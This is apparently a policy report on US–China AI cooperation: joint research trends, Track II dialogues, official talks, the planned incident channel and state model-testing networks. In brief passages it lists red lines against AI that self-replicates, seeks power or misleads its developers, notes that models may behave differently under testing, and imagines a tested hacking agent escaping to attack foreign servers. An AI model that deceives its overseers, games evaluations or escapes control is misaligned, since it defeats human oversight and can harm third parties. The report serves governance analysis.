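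The pandemic can't explain the changes that Flynn and colleagues found, because their data stop before it began. In the life sciences, the decline started in 2019, and removing papers about COVID made no difference. After 2019, China's closed borders could still have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with partners elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues partly avoid this problem because everyone they compared was based in China and lived under the same lockdowns. There is no comparison group for the slow growth in joint AI papers from 2020 to 2021, so the pandemic may account for much of it.

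China's growing scientific independence is the hardest explanation to judge for recent AI research. China began publishing more scientific papers than the United States around 2020, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI examined the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that over half had never left China to study. Researchers like these may need American partners less.

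Independence does not explain the earlier losses well. Chinese researchers with European partners had the same growing opportunities at home, yet only those with American partners showed the break after 2018. Students who avoided the United States mostly went to other foreign universities, and Flynn and colleagues found no rise in the tendency to enroll in China. China also continues to work with foreign researchers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) covers about two million papers and projects that China will lead the world in internationally co-authored AI research. Between 2017 and 2021, however, China had significant ties with only 17 countries, compared with 46 for the United States.

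China's research independence softened the damage to the country as a whole. Aghion and colleagues estimate that its researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the China Initiative, instead of 60,000, but the total kept rising. After 2022, no comparison group exists to separate the effects of independence from those of newer restrictions.

Someone could run such a comparison for AI safety by matching American researchers who had Chinese co-authors in 2022 with others who had British ones. ETO's data would be a reasonable place to start. Finding enough people might be difficult, since a field with as few joint papers as bias research would give very uncertain results. The comparison would also miss projects that researchers considered but never began.

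## Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts hold meetings to discuss AI without planning joint research, and counts of joint papers don't include these meetings. Most are Track II talks, which involve only private experts. They need no laboratory and little money, so many of the rules that hamper joint research hardly affect them.

### How a Track II dialogue works

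Usually a think tank or university in each country organizes the meetings and a private foundation pays. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security institute at Tsinghua University have held talks on AI and national security this way since October 2019. The idea came up at a forum in Beijing that summer, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. The money has come from the Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and from the Berggruen Institute. Neither government can end the talks by cutting their funding, although China's could stop its experts from attending.

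The organizers choose whom to invite. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, has led the American team. Tsinghua draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every meeting. Both sides try to keep the same people so that they can resume an argument where they left off.

Participants normally speak off the record. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, believes that this and the private dinners did a lot to build trust. Some groups publish their conclusions but not the discussion. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day meeting in Beijing, the eighth in its series, and lists the delegates.

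Much of the work is finding ways to discuss alarming subjects calmly. Early on, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. An army that thinks its rival doesn't know about these failures may expect the rival to rush unsafe weapons into service, and then rush its own. The memos showed each team that the other understood the problem. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games in which an AI system causes an accident and the players aren't told whose system it is. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

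Conclusions from these meetings can reach officials through a published statement, a private briefing or a participant who used to work in government. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings talks, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and depend on outsiders to explore ideas. He adds that governments keep "total deniability" and can ignore whatever they dislike.

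Officials sometimes use unofficial meetings, known as Track II, to pass their own ideas to the other government. After China cut off military talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, the Biden administration used Track II meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, then negotiated the details officially. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, described this in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

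### The main dialogues on AI

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which became an independent nonprofit in 2025, runs them. The dialogues bring together participants from China and the West, not just the United States. British government officials signed one of the statements, so the line between Track II and Track 1.5 is not always clear.

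| IDAIS meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | An international process for coordinating on advanced AI |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, and ways to verify it |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Keeping advanced AI under human control |
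| London | April 2026 | Preventing cyberattacks and biological misuse that AI makes easier |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also says that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself or consistently mislead its developers about any of this. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, by the research group FAR.AI, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and the officials were enthusiastic.

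Some of these lines are hard to test. A laboratory could check whether a model copies itself, but people would disagree about when an increase in power is undue. The line on cyberattacks is clearer, but it does not seem to have held well. Two years later the London group warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

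The Brookings–Tsinghua talks produced a glossary of AI terms that lists American and Chinese definitions side by side. The two teams published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on it, found the disagreements themselves useful. When the group discussed "meaningful human control," the members tried to work out why each country understood the phrase as it did, even when they could not agree on one meaning.

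On the afternoon of March 10, 2026, the Safe AI Forum met nearly 20 scholars and other experts at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) lists sessions on domestic regulation, international agreements and future collaboration. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the forum, compared three ways for China and the United States to verify each other's claims about frontier AI, one based on oversight, one on proof and one on infrastructure. The participants reached a "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions," which the organizers did not describe. The participants named by the organizers include one founder of a company that evaluates AI, but nobody from a major AI developer.

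Four days earlier, the forum's staff had been at Tsinghua with experts from China's AI safety association and a government-linked research academy, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). Another group of Western specialists spoke in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026 about losing control of AI. They held private meetings and presented a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting warning signs before a crisis, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

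The main dialogue series have continued at what may be a slower pace, while the number of smaller visits and side meetings has probably risen. IDAIS met three times in its first twelve months and twice in the nineteen months after that. Brookings and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds by January 2025, about two a year. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay by a recent graduate published by China Focus, counts 12 rounds, though its figure may be out of date. NPR called the unofficial dialogue on AI "buzzing" in September 2026, and the essay argues that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" while policy cooperation broke down. The essay lists many active institutions but does not count their meetings over time.

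### How security concerns narrow the talks

Chinese participants don't need an American visa to meet in a third country, but they may still need permission to leave China. Yao and Zhang, both university professors, attended the London meeting in April 2026. The reported permit rules apply more directly to company staff, so the rules are more likely to keep out engineers who build frontier models than professors who study the models' effects.

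Talking can also break export law, because both countries' technology controls can cover a conversation with a foreigner, even an informal one in a third country. China's revised counterespionage law of 2023 adds to the risk because it covers documents and data related to national security without clearly defining them. It is safest for everyone to discuss published work.

Organizers have their own security reasons for avoiding details. In a brief on choosing topics for these talks, IAPS, an AI policy institute, recommends subjects that will neither help anyone build more dangerous systems nor reveal how capable a country's systems are. The advice is sensible, but following it prevents testers from sharing some of what they most need to know. For example, a tester could describe how to write a fair test of hacking ability, but not the setup that made a model much better at hacking than its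 developer expected.

The political risks are also considerable. On September 30, 2026, Britain's security service, MI5, warned that a Chinese institute had been funding academic research on AI and other subjects on behalf of China's state security ministry. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to its projects, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). The warning was about paid research, not dialogues, but an academic who reads it might well turn down the next invitation from an unfamiliar Chinese institute, in some cases rightly.

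Xiao Qian, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks since they began, finds that new sanctions make the talks harder to hold. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the center that helped organize the Fudan meeting, has warned against using AI security to justify "securitizing" scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. Cai's objection applies equally to Chinese exit permits and American visa rules, although Cai mentions neither.

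The people who attend may not be the ones best able to discuss alignment. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, most participants in AI dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, and too few are technical experts or people from industry. IDAIS is an exception on the technical side, since leading computer scientists founded it. There seem to be no attendance figures showing whether laboratory staff used to come more often, but the companies would have good reason to send fewer now.

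### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

American and Chinese weapons scientists once had a much more technical exchange than any of today's AI dialogues. In 1994 the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. They modeled the program on one that was helping Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. The scientists worked for their governments, and the US Department of Energy oversaw the American side, so the exchange was not Track II.

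The scientists kept to subjects on which both countries could gain without discussing warhead design. They worked on export controls and on detecting underground tests, which mattered for the test ban treaty both governments signed in 1996. They also worked on guarding and tracking nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated a system for this at a research institute in Beijing.

By then American politicians were worried about Chinese espionage. The House of Representatives had set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate the transfer of sensitive technology to China. In its report, published in edited form on May 25, 1999, the committee accused China of stealing classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead carried on submarines. It also said China had improved its weapons partly through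 extensive contact with American scientists. All nine members, from both parties, approved the report.

Los Alamos had already fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist whom investigators suspected of passing W-88 secrets to China. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologized to him.

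The laboratory exchange stopped in 1999. The espionage allegations were probably the main reason, but American bombs had also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, and China suspended several other security contacts in response. Congress then restricted visits to the weapons laboratories by people from China and other sensitive countries.

The committee had grounds for concern about scientific contact. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, admitted revealing classified work to Chinese scientists during a visit to Beijing in 1985. He had explained it in conversation, which a search of his luggage could not have detected.

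There is little public evidence that the exchange of the 1990s caused the losses described in the Cox Report. The Chinese document that first alarmed American officials about the W-88 warhead dated from 1988, six years before the exchange began. In April 1999, US intelligence agencies concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons program, but they could not determine how much it had contributed compared with publications, contact between scientists and China's own work. That December, scholars at Stanford, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, disputed much of the Cox committee's evidence.

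Ending the exchange was also bad for American security, because the United States had an interest in China guarding its nuclear material well. The two countries did not hold another joint demonstration of that kind until 2005. A less technical dialogue between the US National Academy of Sciences and Chinese arms control scientists, which began in the late 1980s, survived the scandal. In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of nuclear terms.

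The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue looks much more like the National Academy's talks, which also produced a glossary, than like the laboratory exchange. This probably helps explain why it has lasted. A dialogue without working weapons designers or frontier model engineers risks revealing fewer secrets, but its participants also cannot set up a working system together, as the laboratories did in 1998.

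### Whether the talks influenced governments

Three official agreements resemble ideas that unofficial groups had discussed or proposed. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl says the Brookings–Tsinghua group had agreed on this, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general active in Track II talks, told NPR that the statement was possible only because of years of quiet dialogue. However, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

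The unofficial talks may not have been essential. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The United States had publicly adopted the policy in 2022. The talks may still have helped by showing American officials that China would be willing to say the same thing. Shanahan and Kahl know more about this than most people, but they have an interest in believing that their meetings worked.

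The incident channel that the governments agreed to in September 2026 is a closer match. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) had asked national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans, and Xiao proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" in May 2026. Xiao is well placed to pass on an idea, so the talks may have had some influence. But the governments left out most of the statement's proposals, which included an international body and the registration of powerful models. They also had little need for scientists to suggest a warning line, since Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963.

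When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a new AI dialogue, Bessent said it aimed to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," like terrorists and criminals. The London scientists had discussed the same danger in April. But they met only ten days after Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do, which probably explains why scientists and officials were both worried about hacking. The Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), Tsinghua's account of the London statement, appeared on May 27, nearly two weeks after the summit.

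ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, states that the Track II statements "have informed" official negotiations. They may have, but similar wording is weak evidence of it. The scientists have made so many proposals that a few were likely to resemble later policy even without influencing it. For example, neither government has adopted their proposal in Beijing that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

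Beran's account of the military talks is better evidence, because she was the official who used the unofficial channel. It shows that Track II can help governments that already want to talk. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who takes part in such meetings, told NPR that the meetings can "buy time" and prepare for official talks but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

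### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Critics of these dialogues doubt that Chinese experts can say what they think. Many of these experts work for institutions close to the state, and the China Focus essay points out that Western researchers often cannot tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or a government message. Americans can attack their president's AI policy at such a meeting and keep their jobs, but a Chinese professor who attacked Xi's would be taking a serious risk.

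Defenders of the talks reply that people are franker in private. Samm Sacks, the China specialist who heard the complaint about the AI Action Plan in Shanghai, took part in several Track II discussions on AI in China in the summer of 2026 and found them "very substantive," partly because nobody had to agree on a public statement. Outsiders can't check this, but Chinese participants have also disagreed with one another in public. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cybersecurity scholar, said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed they were heading there. But this is a fairly safe subject for a Chinese scholar, and nobody on the Chinese side answered when a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed.

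A Chinese expert's closeness to the government can also help. Even someone who only repeats the official position shows the Americans what it is, and can report their reaction to influential people in Beijing. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, makes a related point about official talks in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), where he says Chinese participants can engage only with a "green light from the top".

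The lack of freedom matters more for some subjects than for others. An American can download a model to check a Chinese scientist's claim that it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. But if the scientist says that China's military will keep humans in control of its weapons, the American can only weigh the scientist's connections and motives, as a Chinese listener presumably does with a former Pentagon official.

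## Government talks and state AI testing institutes

Private experts can't make commitments for a state, so any firm US–China agreement on AI has to come from meetings between officials or leaders. After each meeting, the two governments usually publish separate accounts, called readouts, which rarely match completely. A promise that appears in both readouts is harder to deny later than one that a single official describes on television.

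| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one government's account only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The talks were constructive | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: objections to chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI talks would begin (on the US side, only in interviews) | US: the talks should keep powerful models from non-state actors |
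| Washington, September 2026 | A formal dialogue, another exchange around November, and an incident channel | US: both countries would call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Apparently no specific agreement on AI | US: humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held them on May 14, 2024, and produced no joint statement or project, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That August the governments agreed to a second round, but it never took place under Biden.

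Neither government explained why, but they seem to have wanted different things. In Geopolitechs' account, China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, and used them to complain about chip controls. The Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers and would not ease chip controls in exchange for talks. With an American election approaching, Chinese officials also had little reason to make concessions to an administration that might leave office in January. Trump's administration was lukewarm about resuming the talks, and for more than a year the two countries' AI negotiations were mostly about chips.

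In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's own summary of the meeting included the same point. The statement covers only that final decision. It doesn't cover AI systems that detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, although their mistakes could mislead the person who decides. It also gives neither country a way to check whether the other complies.

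### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on May 17. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, told a reporter that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had still not formally announced the dialogue.

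American officials had confirmed some of this in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but he added that he wanted some.

Observers disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with moving AI issues into a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's Stanford-hosted forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Progress was slow. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under Trump would take place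 in September, four months after the leaders agreed to it.

### The September agreement

The incident channel began as an American proposal. On September 16, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Bessent had said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks." Four days later, in Manhattan, he proposed an alert system to Chinese officials. Both sides kept chip controls, one of the main sources of friction in the Geneva talks, out of that discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

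China took some days to confirm anything. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges held as part of wider economic and trade consultations. Beijing Daily reported that on September 24 a New York Times reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China had accepted the emergency line that Bessent described. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Trump and Xi had ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced one in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China confirmed it on September 26.

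The two texts differ slightly in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November," while China wrote that they had agreed on "the establishment of" an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November." Since both refer to a "next" exchange, both governments apparently count the Manhattan talks as part of the series. The White House also said the countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still used "AI."

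Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and incident channel seventh. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." The memorandum would be separate from the incident channel, and Xinhua does not explain how the two would relate if an accident involved a military AI system.

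On September 28 a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the deal reflected the American preference for narrow safety warnings over the broad international rules that China had favored. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to continue the dialogue with the Americans, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The reporter may have overestimated the concession, since China can accept a warning line without giving up its wider program.

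### Shenzhen and the weeks since

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to promising technical exchange on safety.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese readout mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

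The most striking claim came from Bessent alone, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go far beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. The two versions would allow quite different weapons, because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. Xi's remark about human control, as China reported it, was about AI in general and did not mention the military. On November 28, Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

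Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate AI session in November. They may have held one privately or counted the Shenzhen meeting as that session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel would need

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability, and the agent escapes and attacks servers in Shanghai. Chinese defenders would see an attack coming from the United States and might mistake it for a government operation. A quick message from the US government explaining whose system it was and how to block it could prevent retaliation.

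A channel that could do this needs a threshold for sending a warning, a contact point with people on duty, an agreed message format and a duty to reply. The United States and China already belong to a treaty with versions of all four, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments negotiated it within months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986. The Soviet Union had told other countries nothing about the accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material and could affect another country's safety. Each member names a contact point that is available at all hours. The convention lists the facts a warning should include, such as the time, place and probable cause, and members must answer requests for more information promptly where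 they reasonably can.

A threshold is harder to define for AI because AI incidents have no measurable quantity comparable to radiation. It might cover any model that gets out of its developer's control, or only one that causes damage abroad. The rules would also have to specify who reports an incident when criminals in a third country misuse a Chinese model that anyone can download. A low threshold would give the people on duty too many false alarms to handle, and a high one might delay a warning until it was useless.

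The companies also need to know the threshold, because their engineers will probably notice an incident before any official does, and neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it normally gives them 15 days. There seems to be no general federal requirement. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a model behaving dangerously inside a laboratory might not count as one.

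The contact point must have the authority to send a message at any hour. If a Chinese duty officer needs approval from several ministries, or an American one has to wait for the NSA to decide what is classified, the agent in Shanghai will have hours to do more damage. The duty officers also need engineers on call who can tell whether a warning is plausible.

An agreed format saves time and limits what a warning gives away. It could cover which model is involved, what it is doing, whether it is still running and what the recipient should block, and leave out how the developer trained the model. Some risk would remain, since telling China which software flaw an agent is exploiting also tells Chinese hackers about it. The line between Washington and Moscow has used written text since 1963, with each side writing in its own language, to reduce the chance of mishearing or hasty translation. An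 AI channel has an additional translation problem because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

A duty to reply matters because China has not always answered American calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Chinese officials have sometimes seen refusing contact as a way to protest, while Americans tend to want contact most when relations are worst. Even a duty to confirm receipt would help, and so would routine practice. Operators on the Moscow line exchanged test messages every hour, and Kelly and colleagues argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

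None of the four is public. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent has said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes found nothing on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials may have settled some of this privately, and publishing an exact threshold could show an adversary what it can get away with. But naming the responsible office publicly would do little harm, and neither government has done so yet.

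### Who leads the delegations

The American delegation in Geneva was led by technology and security officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation instead of the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance for China. The science ministry, the internet regulator and the industry ministry had supporting roles.

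In 2026 economic officials took over the talks. Bessent spent most of his career in finance, and his counterpart, He Lifeng, is the vice premier responsible for economic policy. Both are much more powerful than the people who led the Geneva talks and can reach their presidents quickly. Neither government seems to have published a list of who attended to discuss AI, so it is unclear whether anyone who tests models was there.

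The Treasury is one of the three agencies developing the classified hacking benchmark, which helps explain why Bessent is the official offering to exchange testing practices with China. He is well placed to know what the United States could safely share, but because his department is helping to build a secret test, he also has a strong reason to share very little.

### The network of state testing institutes

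Technical staff from some governments already exchange testing practices. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States and 26 other countries signed a declaration on AI risks at the summit. A year later, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

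The network's joint tests are modest and useful. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1, a downloadable Meta model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, testers examined two downloadable models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They also found that they could not rely entirely on another AI model to grade the answers. In July 2025 the members reported on a third exercise, which tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of private information.

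In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network fairly accurately, since its members mostly work on making tests reliable and don't set rules for companies. It also helped keep the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety, in the group.

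China has never been a member. The security argument for leaving it out is reasonable. Testers who trust one another can discuss how they got dangerous behavior out of an unreleased model, and they would be more guarded with a Chinese colleague present. Companies might also stop lending models to an institute that shared its findings with Beijing. But the argument is weak for the first two exercises, because they used models that any Chinese laboratory could already download. Chinese testers might well have helped with the Mandarin questions.

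China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025 at an event alongside a global AI summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Several members test models, but the association mainly helps Chinese experts speak to foreigners and advise their own government. It does not appear to have a large testing staff or any legal power over companies.

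The Chinese association is an awkward partner for CAISI or the British institute because, unlike CAISI, it does not belong to a government department and has no agreements with developers. A foreign tester comparing methods would probably learn more from the Shanghai laboratory directly, but could not assume that the laboratory represented the state. CAISI is also a difficult partner for China, since its recent public reports have mostly been about Chinese models.

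### Why alarm brought the governments together

Alarm over AI in 2026 led to classified tests and travel permits for researchers, which restrict contact between scientists. It also seems to be why the US and Chinese presidents took up the subject. Once leaders treat an issue as a grave threat, they take decisions about it away from scientists and lower officials. They then guard the information more closely, but they also have a reason to talk to the rival's leaders if the danger could spread across borders.

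The timing supports this. The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April. When Bessent announced the dialogue in May, he mentioned Mythos in the same answer.

But trade is a rival explanation for the AI talks. In 2026 both governments wanted to extend a tariff truce and hold a series of friendly summits, and leaders at such summits need things to announce. An AI dialogue took little effort to add to the talks that Bessent and He were already holding. The Geneva meeting, almost two years before Mythos, also followed a summit meant to calm relations. The alarm and the truce coincided in 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. The alarm seems to explain the narrow focus on warnings and non-state actors, though the truce seems to better explain the choice of negotiators and dates.

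If the dialogue depends mainly on the truce, it is fragile. When China cut off military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it also suspended official climate talks, though the dispute had nothing to do with climate. New American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal are already testing the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Bessent insists that competition will not affect the agreement on military AI, but he can speak only for the American side, and the Chinese government has often linked issues that Americans wanted to keep separate.

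### Whether official talks can replace scientific contact

Official talks can do some things that scientists can't. Only governments can staff an incident channel or promise not to treat its warnings as threats. A formal dialogue would also give officials a reason to risk approving a visa for a visiting tester, waiving a funding rule for one joint project or letting a Chinese engineer travel.

Government talks are less suited to improving the tests themselves. Anyone in China can already read the methods that CAISI and NIST publish, so talks would add something new only if they included unpublished methods, and the most important of these are now likely to be classified. The administration has refused to show its testing framework to the American public, so it seems unlikely to show much of it to Beijing.

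Sending scientists as official delegates would be a better arrangement, but they can still reach agreements that later research shows to be flawed, as they did in 1958. That year, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and six of their allies met in Geneva to work out whether their governments could detect secret nuclear tests. After seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide system of roughly 170 monitoring stations on land, and negotiations for a test ban began that autumn. Within months, data from American underground explosions showed that the experts had been too optimistic about telling small blasts from earthquakes. Soviet officials suspected the Americans of inventing a technical excuse, and the dispute helped keep underground tests out of the ban signed in 1963. It took new experiments and years of work by seismologists to find out how far wrong the experts had been.

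## What is lost for alignment and evaluation

Scientists learned that the 1958 experts had been too optimistic only because someone collected more data. Mistakes in AI safety also tend to surface when another team studies the same problem. If American and Chinese researchers see less of each other's work, they may miss flaws in their models and produce test results that nobody can compare. Their governments may also misjudge each other's intentions.

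### Flaws that another team would find

Suppose a model has 100 hidden flaws, and a team in California has a 60 percent chance of finding each one. On average, it misses 40. An equally good team in Beijing then tests the same model. If its chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether the Californians found it, the Beijing team finds an average of 24 of those 40, leaving 16.

Real teams are less independent than that, because they use many of the same public tests and a flaw that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other. Suppose the Beijing team finds only 30 percent of what the Californians missed. Then 28 flaws remain (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28). The Beijing team still finds 60 flaws, but the Californians already know about 48 of them, so its value to them depends heavily on how much its methods differ from theirs.

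The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how far American and Chinese testers' findings overlap. Language is one reason to expect differences. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, its answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. A team that tested only in English would have missed most of this agreement. The two countries' researchers may also have different strengths. In an older review, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, found that Chinese researchers did strong work on robustness but less on interpreting the internals of frontier models.

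Closer contact can reduce this benefit even while it makes both teams better. If the teams trade methods until each finds 70 percent of flaws, but the Beijing team still catches only 30 percent of what the California team misses, 21 flaws remain. That is better than 28 but worse than the 16 that two independent teams would leave. Teams may find the most flaws by working separately and comparing results afterward, so secrecy over results probably does more damage here than limits on travel.

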